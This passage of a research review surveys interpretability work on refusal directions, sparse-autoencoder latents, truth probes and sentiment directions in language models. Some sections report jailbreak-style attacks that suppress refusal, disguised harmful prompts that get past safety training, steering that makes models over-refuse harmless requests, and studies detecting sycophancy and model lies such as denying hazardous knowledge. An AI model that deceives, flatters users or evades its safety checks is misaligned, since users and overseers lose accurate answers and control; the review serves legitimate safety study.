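| GSM8K, arithmetic problems answered correctly | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

The latent made the model refuse nearly all unsafe prompts, but at a strength of 12 the model also refused most safe ones and gave far fewer correct answers on benchmarks. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers that could explain the lower scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the model instead began choosing option C much more often than the others. The system prompt caused fewer of these problems and protected better against multi-turn attacks, but it blocked fewer single-turn unsafe prompts.

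O'Brien and colleagues ran a control experiment with another latent active in the same refusal, one that made the model talk about Western philosophy. Raising its strength also lowered benchmark scores, in some cases more than the refusal latent did. This suggests that the damage comes mainly from forcing any latent to a high value on every token, rather than from refusal being entangled with general abilities, the possibility they raise. A smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off. Refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80%, while refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts rose from 8% to 61%.

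This is compatible with the finding of Arditi and colleagues that removing the refusal direction does little harm to a model's performance. Removal subtracts only as much of the direction as an activation contains, while fixing a latent at a high value adds a large vector even when the text has nothing to do with refusal. They also found that removing a direction disturbed a model's predictions less than adding one did.

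### Harmful content and the decision to refuse

By 2025, researchers were using larger public dictionaries to look for separate steps in refusal. For example, a model might first detect that a request is about a weapon, then answer or refuse on that basis. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for latents corresponding to each step.

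They computed the usual difference of means from harmful and harmless instructions. At every layer, they kept only the ten latents whose decoder vectors were closest to this difference. They then ranked these latents by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each latent affects a chosen output. For refusal, the output was the first word of the reply, usually the "I" of "I am sorry" or the first word of an answer that complies.

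They needed the first step because attribution patching on the whole dictionary often returned irrelevant latents. The method compares only two possible first words of a reply, "I" and "Here", and many things besides refusal can affect which one the model uses. Cosine similarity alone worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, probably because it favoured latents from the layer that had supplied the direction. Combining the two methods gave the small sets of latents with the strongest effect on refusal.

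The labelled direction therefore determined which latents were eligible. Yeo and colleagues also used it to judge success, treating the effect of the full direction as an upper limit for any set of latents. They acknowledge that a poor direction would lead to poor candidates. For the main comparison, they chose latents on the same prompts they used for testing, so the results show how well a few latents can account for refusal on those prompts, not how well the selection carries over to new ones.

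Yeo and colleagues compared the latents for seven categories of harmful request to separate harm from refusal. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category's set, and they interpreted these as refusal latents. They interpreted the rest, which varied by category, as representing kinds of harm. When they weakened each group separately, the shared latents affected refusal more than even the latents specific to the category being tested.

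Weakening the harm latents reduced the activity of the refusal latents by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Weakening random latents reduced it by 5% and 19%, even though the random sets were 100 times larger. This is good evidence that the harm latents feed into the refusal latents, as expected. It is less certain that the refusal latents, which are shared across harm categories, represent refusal. A latent for harmfulness in general would also appear in every category and could also be an intermediate step between a particular kind of harm and the refusal.

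Disguised requests provide another way to separate harm latents from refusal latents. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful prompts that had got past the models' safety training with plainly worded versions that the models refused. In Llama, the refusal latents were 40% less active on the disguised prompts, but the harm latents were only 10% less active, which is consistent with the model still detecting the harmful content without refusing. The separation was less clear in Gemma, where the reductions were 73% and 49%.

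The distinction between harmfulness and refusal predates the dictionary work. Arditi and colleagues cite two studies, from 2023 and 2024, that used harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction for harmfulness and argued that it differed from refusal. In one, attacks that made the model comply hardly changed the harmfulness direction. Arditi and colleagues found that a similar attack strongly suppressed their refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B, which is consistent with the two being different.

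In 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal more explicitly, again using labelled examples. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, they extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Intervening on the two directions had separate effects, and models could still represent a request as harmful when an attack had suppressed the refusal. Zhao and colleagues thus reached much the same conclusion as Yeo and colleagues without a dictionary, by looking at a different token.

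What a dictionary adds is more detail about the kinds of harm. Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for latents in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B that affect the refusal direction in a later one. For each latent $i$ with decoder vector $d_i$, they calculated

$$s_i = \sum_t d_i \cdot \nabla_{x_t}\,(r \cdot x'),$$

where $x_t$ is the early activation at token $t$, $r$ is the refusal direction and $x'$ is the later activation at the last token of the prompt. The score is high if a small increase along $d_i$ would move the later activation towards refusal.

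Lee and colleagues used three harmless prompts that could sound suspicious but that Gemma normally answered. For "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", the top latents included ones for sexual content, sexual violence and domination. A question about testing a new bacterium led to latents for death and infectious disease, and one about getting a client to pay led to latents for scams, concealment and fakes. When they added one of these latents while Gemma processed the prompt, Gemma refused, and the refusal often matched the latent. With the scam latent, for example, it declined to help with scamming people.

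The explanations in the replies are weak evidence by themselves, because models can invent reasons for a refusal, as Gemma 7B did with yoga. Adding these latents moved the later activation along the refusal direction more than adding randomly chosen ones did, which is stronger evidence. But there are very few examples, and Lee and colleagues chose both the prompts and the early layer by hand. They needed the known refusal direction to calculate the scores, but they found the concepts of sexual content and infectious disease without specifying or labelling them beforehand.

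### Eleven kinds of refusal

The studies so far mostly treat refusal as a response to harmful requests. Models also decline requests that lack necessary information, require abilities the model doesn't have, or assume the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) divided refusals into 11 categories, six of them related to safety and content policy. For each category, they computed a difference of means from at least 32 prompts that should lead to refusal and an equal number of ordinary ones.

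In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that there is no single direction for all refusals.

The way the directions were constructed can, on its own, produce a cosine of 0.5 between two categories. Ten of the 11 directions started from the same set of ordinary prompts. If the average activations for two kinds of refused request are as far from each other as each is from the average for the ordinary prompts, the three points form an equilateral triangle. The two directions are then 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5 even if the two kinds of request have nothing in common except that they differ from the ordinary ones. The cosines therefore show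 that the directions differ, but they can't establish a common refusal component.

The interventions are better evidence for one. Adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The directions differed mainly in how the model refused, which could be by citing a policy, asking for missing information or politely avoiding the request. Removing the safety direction greatly reduced safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities, or that treated it as human.

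Joad and colleagues then searched existing dictionaries for Gemma and Llama. They ranked each latent $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = P(z_j > 0 \mid \text{refused}) - P(z_j > 0 \mid \text{answered}),$$

the difference between how often it was active on prompts that the model correctly refused and on ordinary prompts that it answered. For each category, they averaged the decoder vectors of the top ten latents. The resulting directions resembled the differences of means and had similar effects when added to activations. This shows that the dictionaries contained material for reconstructing the directions. Because both methods used labels for the same categories, though, some resemblance is expected.

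The latents reveal structure that a single difference of means cannot show. Many were active for several types of refusal and formed a shared core, while a long tail of more specialised latents varied with the topic or style. This could explain why different directions have similar effects on the refusal rate but lead to different wording. But Joad and colleagues only looked at activations on the token just before the reply. A latent that activates on a weapon mentioned earlier in the prompt might not be active there, so the shared core may not include all the harm latents that Yeo and colleagues or Lee and colleagues found.

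### Different directions with the same effect

Labelled methods give different directions even for safety refusals alone. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared the difference of means with two vectors they trained to control refusal. They trained one to make example responses more probable and the other to favour responses with the desired behaviour over those without it. The cosines between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B.

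Nevertheless, all three vectors worked through much the same parts of the model. Cheng and colleagues traced the connections that carried each vector's effect and found that about a tenth of them reproduced most of it. A smaller set of connections for one vector overlapped by about 90% or more with a larger set for another. The connections identified for one vector also transmitted most of the effect of the others, whereas random sets twice as large transmitted less than 10%.

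This limits what cosine similarity can show when researchers look for a refusal latent. A latent with a cosine of only 0.3 to the difference of means may still have the same function, since another labelled method can produce a vector that is just as far away and affects refusal through the same connections. A high cosine is good evidence, though, that a dictionary contains the known direction.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) found such a latent for a different kind of refusal. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B factual questions and compared the times it declined to answer with the times it made something up. All 147 refusals were for questions about events after the model's training data ended, and they usually began with phrases like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei did not test whether the same direction controls refusals of harmful requests.

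The known direction came from a linear probe trained on the labelled answers. Kazei then ranked the 32,768 latents of a public SAE in three ways, including by cosine similarity with the probe's direction and by the difference in activity between refusals and wrong answers. The leading latents were related to hedging, official-sounding language, politeness and apologies. Only one latent was in the top eight of all three rankings. It promoted the word "As", which began most refusals.

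The latent's cosine with the probe's direction was only 0.16 or 0.25, depending on which questions Kazei used to train the probe. That is higher than the roughly 0.10 expected for the best of 32,768 random vectors in this model's 2,048 dimensions, but the two directions are at least 75 degrees apart. Even so, adding the latent's decoder vector made a refusal opening the most likely next token on each of 30 questions that the model had previously answered wrongly.

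Only about a third of the resulting replies became actual refusals. In the others, the model began as if to refuse and then answered anyway. Adding the probe's direction produced about the same proportion of refusals, as did making the reply start with the usual opening words of a refusal. The latent and the probe's direction therefore control how the reply begins, but mostly not whether the model goes on to refuse.

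The evidence for the polite and apologetic latents is mostly correlational. The apology latent was active on 97% of refusals, but increasing it did not make the model begin with an apology. The SAE also explained only about half of the variance in these activations and was trained on the base version of the model. Its latents plausibly describe the tone of the model's refusals, but only the latent for the opening word has been shown to affect the model's behavior.

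## Truth: probes that separate true from false statements

A refusal is visible in a model's reply, but whether the model represents a statement as true is harder to observe, because models can write false sentences even when they have the right information. Researchers therefore trained probes to separate statements they knew to be true from ones they knew to be false. These labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model represents it as true, so a probe can also succeed by detecting anything else that correlates with truth in the training examples. Much of the later work tries to rule this out.

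### Early probes and what they missed

Azaria and Mitchell published an early truth probe in 2023. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), they gave a model single statements on several topics, recorded its activations at one layer and trained a small neural network to predict from them whether each statement was true. The network was highly accurate, but all its training statements were affirmative. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested it on negated statements, it failed. They concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

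Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used linear probes and also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. Their examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question has several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 question-answer pairs. They trained a separate probe for each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in LLaMA 7B. The probes for many heads did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs. They split the pairs at random, so answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test data.

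To steer the model, Li and colleagues took the heads with the most accurate probes and added a vector to each head's output:

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the head's truthful direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the intervention raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. A model can score well on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment", so the evaluation also measured how informative the answers were. There was a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. Gains on three other benchmarks were smaller.

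### Statements that pull truth and its correlates apart

Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets to address the objection that a probe might detect something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. Each dataset uses one template, such as a city and its country, a Spanish word and its English meaning, or a comparison of two numbers. Besides the negated statements, they added reversed comparisons, with "smaller than" in place of "larger than". A probe trained on both versions can't rely on a property that correlates with truth in only one of them.

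The researchers first located the relevant activations. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and a request to label it true or false. They then replaced individual activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true. Three groups of activations affected the answer: those at the city's name, those at the end of the statement and its punctuation, and those at the point where the model was about to answer. The researchers used the second group because by then the model has processed the whole statement but has not begun to form its answer.

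Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were over 95% accurate on the Spanish translations, in both the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. The two datasets have little in common apart from truth, so this is good evidence that the feature the probes found isn't tied to one topic.

Truth may also correlate with how probable the text is. For ordinary statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. For negated statements, the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns a high probability to "France" even after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. The models therefore represent something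 about truth beyond the plausibility of the text.

All the statements in the datasets are simple and uncontroversial, so they can't be used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, which does distinguish truth from popular belief, but their models and training data were different, so the two results don't show that one direction passes both tests.

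Marks and Tegmark tested the directions causally by adding them to activations while the models labelled Spanish translations as true or false. They scored the change on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. The table gives results for probes trained on city statements and their negations, and for a difference-of-means direction computed from the likely and unlikely text.

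| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means, likely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the last row, a direction for probable text classified truth poorly but made the models label many false translations as true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in this dataset. If so, a strong effect on these statements does not by itself show that a direction represents truth. The negated translations, where the correlation is strongly negative, would be a stricter test.

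### Finding truth without labels

In contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues take pairs of statements, $x^+$ and $x^-$, with opposite truth values and train a probe $p$ to minimise

$$\big(p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. If each pair consisted of a statement and its negation, a probe for the word "not" would make both terms small. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues compute the mean activation separately for each side of the pairs and subtract it before training. Other properties that differ within every pair can still make the loss small, and someone has to decide afterwards which end of the direction means "true".

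Bürger and colleagues compared this method with three labelled ones on an instruction-tuned LLaMA 3 8B. They trained each probe on simple affirmative and negated statements and tested it on statements about a topic left out of the training data. They also tested it on the model's own replies in role-play scenarios, such as one where an estate agent needs to sell a house with termites. The table shows mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across training runs.

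| Probe | New topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| Their own probe, with a correction for negation | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 93.8 ± 1.5 |
| Difference of means | 92.2 ± 0.4 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 79 ± 8 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8 ± 6.4 | 73 ± 12 |

Logistic regression was the most accurate on new topics but lost about 15 points on the role-play replies. Contrast-consistent search was the least accurate on both and varied the most between runs, so leaving out the labels clearly gave worse results. The role-play test is small, though, because it uses only the 49 lies and 55 truthful answers, out of 208 replies, that one of the researchers judged by hand to be unambiguous.

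### A second dimension for negated statements

Bürger and colleagues also explain why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They model the activation for a statement as

$$\hat a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean for its dataset, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does the same for affirmative statements, but negation reverses it.

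Affirmative statements therefore separate along $t_A = t_G + t_P$ and negated ones along $t_N = t_G - t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these two directions is

$$\cos(t_A, t_N) = \frac{\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2}{\|t_G\|^2 + \|t_P\|^2}.$$

A probe trained on affirmative statements still works on negated ones when $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. On negated statements, its accuracy drops to chance when the two vectors are equally long, and its answers are reversed when $t_P$ is longer. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were perpendicular in middle layers and aligned in later ones.

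This also explains why a plain difference of means did so well. If half of the true and half of the false statements are negated, the $t_P$ terms cancel and the difference of means is exactly $2t_G$.

The estimated $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the score tends to rank them in the wrong order. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not reveal a third major dimension, though Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth takes up at least two. When they removed both directions, true and false statements about cities were still separable, but along a direction that did not transfer to other topics. A probe trained on a single topic can therefore be accurate for a reason specific to that topic.

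### What sparse dictionaries returned

A search for a truth latent in a sparse dictionary can easily find a latent for talk about truth instead. Several Gemma Scope latents have automatic labels that refer to truth, but such labels come from the texts on which a latent is most active, and those texts may only share words such as "truth" or "honestly". A latent for such words would be active on "It is true that Paris is in Germany" and inactive on "Paris is in France", while a latent for truth itself would do the opposite. The city statements of Marks and Tegmark can distinguish the two because they contain no words about truth.

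Nobody seems to have published a latent of the second kind with a score against a labelled truth direction, though one could exist in the large literature on dictionaries. Truth has nothing comparable to the refusal latent in Qwen, for which Kissane and colleagues reported both a cosine similarity and an intervention. The closest candidate is the latent for correct answers that neverix and colleagues reported. But a correct answer is not the same as a true statement, and Marks and Tegmark exclude question answering from their definition of truth.

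Training on ordinary text may make an SAE less likely to learn a latent for truth. Most factual statements in such text are presumably true, so a latent for "true" would have to be active very often, which the sparsity rules discourage. The SAE could instead represent truth through the constant it adds to every reconstruction and need a latent only for false statements, but these may be too rare for it to learn one. Even in the true/false datasets of Bürger and colleagues, the two truth directions accounted for only about 10% of the raw variance.

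In *The Hypocrisy Gap*, Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026) built a truth direction from many latents. They asked three chat models whether a claim was factually correct and passed the activation at the last token of the prompt through a public SAE. They then trained a logistic regression on the latents to separate true claims from false ones, with an L1 penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. The labels therefore determined which latents were used and how they were weighted, while the dictionary only provided the candidates. Because the model is about to answer "Yes" or "No" at the last prompt token, the direction may represent the coming answer as much as the truth of the claim.

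Shiromani and colleagues aimed to detect sycophancy, here meaning that a model agrees with a user who is wrong. They calculated a score $T$ for the true claim under a neutral prompt and a score $F$ for the model's reply to a user who insisted on a wrong answer. The hypocrisy gap is $T - F$. A large gap should mean that the model represents the truth but argues against it.

The gap detected sycophantic replies with an AUROC of 0.73 on Gemma 2 2B, 0.59 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.55 on Qwen3 1.7B, where the confidence interval included chance. $F$ alone had an AUROC of 0.24 on Gemma and 0.36 on Llama. Reversing the score changes these to 0.76 and 0.64, so a low $F$ predicted sycophancy slightly better than the gap did on both models, and the supposed internal belief $T$ added nothing. Shiromani and colleagues instead take the low AUROCs as a sign that $F$ is a poor indicator. $F$ is also averaged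 over the whole reply, including the final line in which the model states whether the user is correct, so it may partly measure that verdict.

Much higher values, 0.96 on Gemma 7B and 0.94 on Mistral 7B, came from SAEs that Shiromani and colleagues had fine-tuned on part of the same benchmark. They describe these SAEs as specialised diagnostic tools. Because of this fine-tuning, the values do not show that an ordinary dictionary contains a truth direction.

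Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether SAE latents help detect deception. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, using either activations from one layer of Gemma 2 27B or the 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope dictionary for that layer. They tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression. The last two columns show probes trained on half of each test set instead. These probes used activations or latents at a follow-up question that asked whether the reply had been deceptive.

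| Kind of lie | Activations | Latents | Activations, trained on the same kind | Latents, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model claims a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Model hides the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Model picks a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Model denies hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

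The latents did about as well as the activations, but in three of the four transfer tests neither was better than chance. The probes for denied knowledge tended to rank lies as more honest than honest replies. The last two columns are more informative about the dictionary because both methods worked there, and the latents lost little of the signal. But a probe that can use all 131,072 latents does not show whether any one of them represents deception. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the small differences mean little.

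In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 2 dictionaries to study answerability, which is whether a question can be answered. Probes on the residual stream outperformed SAE latents on data like the training examples. On other data, the latents ranged from almost random to better than the probes, so a latent that performs well on one dataset may not match the concept in general.

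### Latents for known and unknown names

Dictionary searches had more success with a related property, whether the model knows anything about a person or thing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known or unknown according to whether the model answered correctly. They then compared how often each Gemma Scope latent was active on known and unknown names, and selected the latents that best separated the two across all four types.

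Ferrando and colleagues used labels to select the latents, without starting from a known direction. They also tested the latents by steering. Strengthening an "unknown" latent could make the chat model decline questions about names it could recall facts about, and strengthening a "known" latent could make it give made-up facts about names it couldn't. The dictionaries were trained on the base model, which suggests that chat training used a distinction the base model already represented.

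These latents represent something about the model's knowledge, not whether a statement is true. "Paris is in Germany" is false but contains only known names. Earlier work had already explored the idea that models represent what they know. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. In 2024, Gottesman and Geva trained a probe to estimate, from a model's activations at a name, how well the model would answer questions about it. The dictionary added separate latents whose effects the researchers could trace. For example, the "unknown" latents weakened the attention that normally carries facts from a name to the end of the prompt.

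### How many dimensions truth takes up

One reason for the lack of a truth latent may be that truth does not lie along a single direction. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared a single axis with a full linear probe in 14 models of up to about three billion parameters. The data were pairs of statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". For each pair, Vicidomini took the difference between the two activations at the final full stop, then found the axis along which these differences were largest overall. Swapping the statements in a pair only reverses the sign of the difference, so the axis does not depend on which one is labelled "true", although someone still needs to know the facts to write the pairs.

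In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the axis had an AUROC of 0.94 on 45 common facts, compared with 0.99 for the probe. The values were 0.79 and 0.85 on 250 pairs about more obscure facts, and 0.64 and 0.84 on a mixture that included TruthfulQA. Vicidomini concludes that truth takes up more dimensions when the model doesn't know the facts and when the statements are of different kinds.

The gap is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a logistic regression beat a reading along the truth direction even in the toy model of truth and length, where truth has only one dimension. It did so by cancelling the interference from length.

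The same problem affects an observation by Li and colleagues. They trained a second probe perpendicular to the first, found that it still did better than chance, and concluded that truth lies in a subspace. In the toy model, the direction perpendicular to the one found by logistic regression is (1, 1). Along it, the true statements score 5 and −3 and the false ones score 3 and −5, so a threshold of 4 classifies three of the four correctly.

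Reversals are better evidence, because this kind of interference would not normally make a general truth direction point the wrong way. Vicidomini found that an axis derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on new affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. These results support Bürger and colleagues' two-dimensional account in a different model.

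Vicidomini also computed a separate truth axis for each of 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer. In some groups of three axes, the product of the three pairwise cosines was negative, so no choice of signs for the axes could make all three cosines positive. This happened in 1.7% of groups in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and in 30.5% in OLMo 2 1B. The OLMo figure probably includes a lot of noise, because only 13 of its 33 axes separated true from false reasonably well, and axes estimated from noise have cosines of random sign. These results come from one preprint on small models, and larger models may represent truth more uniformly.

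It is hard for a single latent to match the general truth direction $t_G$, even when truth is represented in only two dimensions. In the model of Bürger and colleagues, the four kinds of statement have activations along $t_G + t_P$, $t_G - t_P$ and their opposites. As with truth and length, a dictionary with one latent for each kind is sparser than one with separate latents for $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$, so training favours one latent for each kind.

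The cosine of −0.415 puts the affirmative and negated truth directions about 115 degrees apart. If they are equally long, the general direction lies halfway between them, and the latent for true affirmative statements would have a cosine of only 0.54 with it, even if the dictionary represented all four kinds of statement perfectly. On a balanced set of statements, this latent would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. But on affirmative statements alone, it would look like a perfect truth latent, so a search that leaves out negations would repeat the mistake of the early probes.

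## Sentiment: one direction found by several labelled methods

Sentiment, here meaning whether a text is positive or negative about its subject, is easier to label than truth because readers mostly agree on it and large collections of rated reviews exist. It is also one of the first high-level properties that researchers found in a single unit of a language model.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without using sentiment labels. The network processes text in order, updating an internal state of 4,096 units as it goes. They then ran labelled reviews through the network and fitted a sparse logistic regression, with an L1 penalty, to predict sentiment from its final state. They inspected each unit's contribution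 and found one that corresponded directly to sentiment.

On IMDB film reviews, a threshold on this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, while a classifier that could use all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Fixing the unit at +1 made the network generate positive reviews, and fixing it at −1 produced negative ones, though these sometimes included positive sentences.

The network learned the unit without labels, but Radford and colleagues needed labels to find it, as do most people who search a dictionary for a known concept. There are two reasons not to expect the same result in other models. Sentiment helps predict much of the text in a product review, so training on reviews strongly favoured learning it. Recurrent networks of this type also process each unit of the state separately, so single units have a special role that single entries of a transformer's residual stream don't have.

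### Five methods and one direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for sentiment in transformers from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They built short film reviews from a template in which the adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. They then used five methods to compute a direction from the activations at the adjectives. Three were the difference of means, logistic regression and the first principal component. The fourth, k-means, sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the line between their centres. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction for its effect on the model's next-word prediction.

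K-means and principal component analysis use no labels, but the researchers chose words that differed mainly in sentiment, much as Marks and Tegmark chose statements that differed mainly in whether they were true.

To test a direction, Tigges and colleagues replaced an activation's component along it with the component from a review of the opposite sentiment. If $x$ is the original activation, $x_o$ is the one from the other review and $\hat d$ is the unit direction, the new activation is

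$$x' = x + \big((x_o - x)\cdot \hat d\big)\,\hat d.$$

The table shows how often this reversed the sentiment of the word that Pythia 1.4B predicted, using the best layer for each method. The researchers did not use the Treebank, a collection of phrases from real film reviews, to find the directions. The other two columns are for the first layer of GPT-2 Small. "Extreme tokens" are the 0.1% of tokens in web text furthest towards each end of the direction, and the column gives the share whose sentiment matched GPT-4's judgement.

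| Method | Cosine with difference of means | Extreme tokens correct | Template reviews reversed | Treebank phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1 | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Principal component | 0.95 | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| K-means | 0.83 | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| DAS | 0.87 | 86% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | 0.01 | – | 0.0% | 0.6% |

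The lowest cosine similarity between any two of the directions found by the five methods was 0.73. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy approximations of one direction. They agree much more closely than the three refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared, although this result comes from a small set of words that differ in little besides sentiment.

DAS reversed three times as many Treebank phrases as the difference of means did, a larger gap than the cosines would lead one to expect. The cosines come from a different model, so the two sets of results can't be combined directly, but the gap is a reason not to treat a cosine of 0.87 as proof of equal effect. DAS has an advantage because it optimises the effect itself, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it may overfit or produce unusual activations. DAS reversed fewer Treebank phrases when they let it use two or three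 dimensions instead of one, so there was no sign that sentiment needs the extra dimension that Bürger and colleagues needed for truth.

The direction also reflects negation, not just whether individual words are positive or negative. Tigges and colleagues tested 27 examples with negation, such as "Don't doubt it", in GPT-2 Small. Between the first and tenth layers, the negated word's position along the direction changed sign in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the method used to find the direction.

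### Sentiment at commas

Tigges and colleagues also found that models gather sentiment at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas, full stops and the word "movie", which they call summarisation. In one test, Pythia 2.8B was given short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them, and predicted how one of them would feel about an invitation. Swapping the information at the commas after the two descriptions reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 37%, and swapping it at the words before the commas, with the commas left alone, reduced that preference by 38%.

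In a similar test with full stops, summarisation mattered more as the distance between the phrases and the question grew. When the question followed directly, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, it had 1.15 times the effect.

A test on real reviews used Treebank examples that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, a loss of 36% of the above-chance accuracy, so the commas account for nearly half of the direction's effect on accuracy. The model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, measured in logits, fell by 71% with the direction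 removed at all tokens and by 18% with it removed only at commas. By that measure, the commas account for only about a quarter of the effect.

A latent that is active on "great" and "lovely" could look like a good sentiment latent but miss the sentiment the model stores at the comma afterwards. A dictionary could also split sentiment by position, with one latent for positive words and another for punctuation after a positive clause. Reading the texts on which a latent is most active would probably not show what it misses, so a search should also check neutral tokens.

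### Sentiment as a test of dictionaries

Gao and colleagues, who included Radford and Sutskever, assumed that a good dictionary should contain properties such as sentiment and the language of a text. They tested one latent at a time, which resembles the way the sentiment neuron was judged. Their 61 tasks include Amazon reviews, the languages of European Parliament debates, people's occupations, news topics and toxic comments.

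The baseline for the GPT-4 dictionaries was the best single entry of the residual stream, which had an average loss of 0.600, compared with $\ln 2$, or 0.693, for a probe that always gives a probability of one half. The best latents beat this baseline, and their scores improved throughout training, although training used no labels. In the largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, those that did well on the tasks began to develop only after about 10 billion of the 40 billion training tokens.

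Larger dictionaries generally scored better too, but this is weaker evidence than improvement at a fixed dictionary size, because a search over more latents is more likely to find a good one by luck. The baseline is easy to beat, however, since single entries of the residual stream have no special meaning. A difference-of-means baseline for each task would have shown how much worse a dictionary does than a labelled direction.

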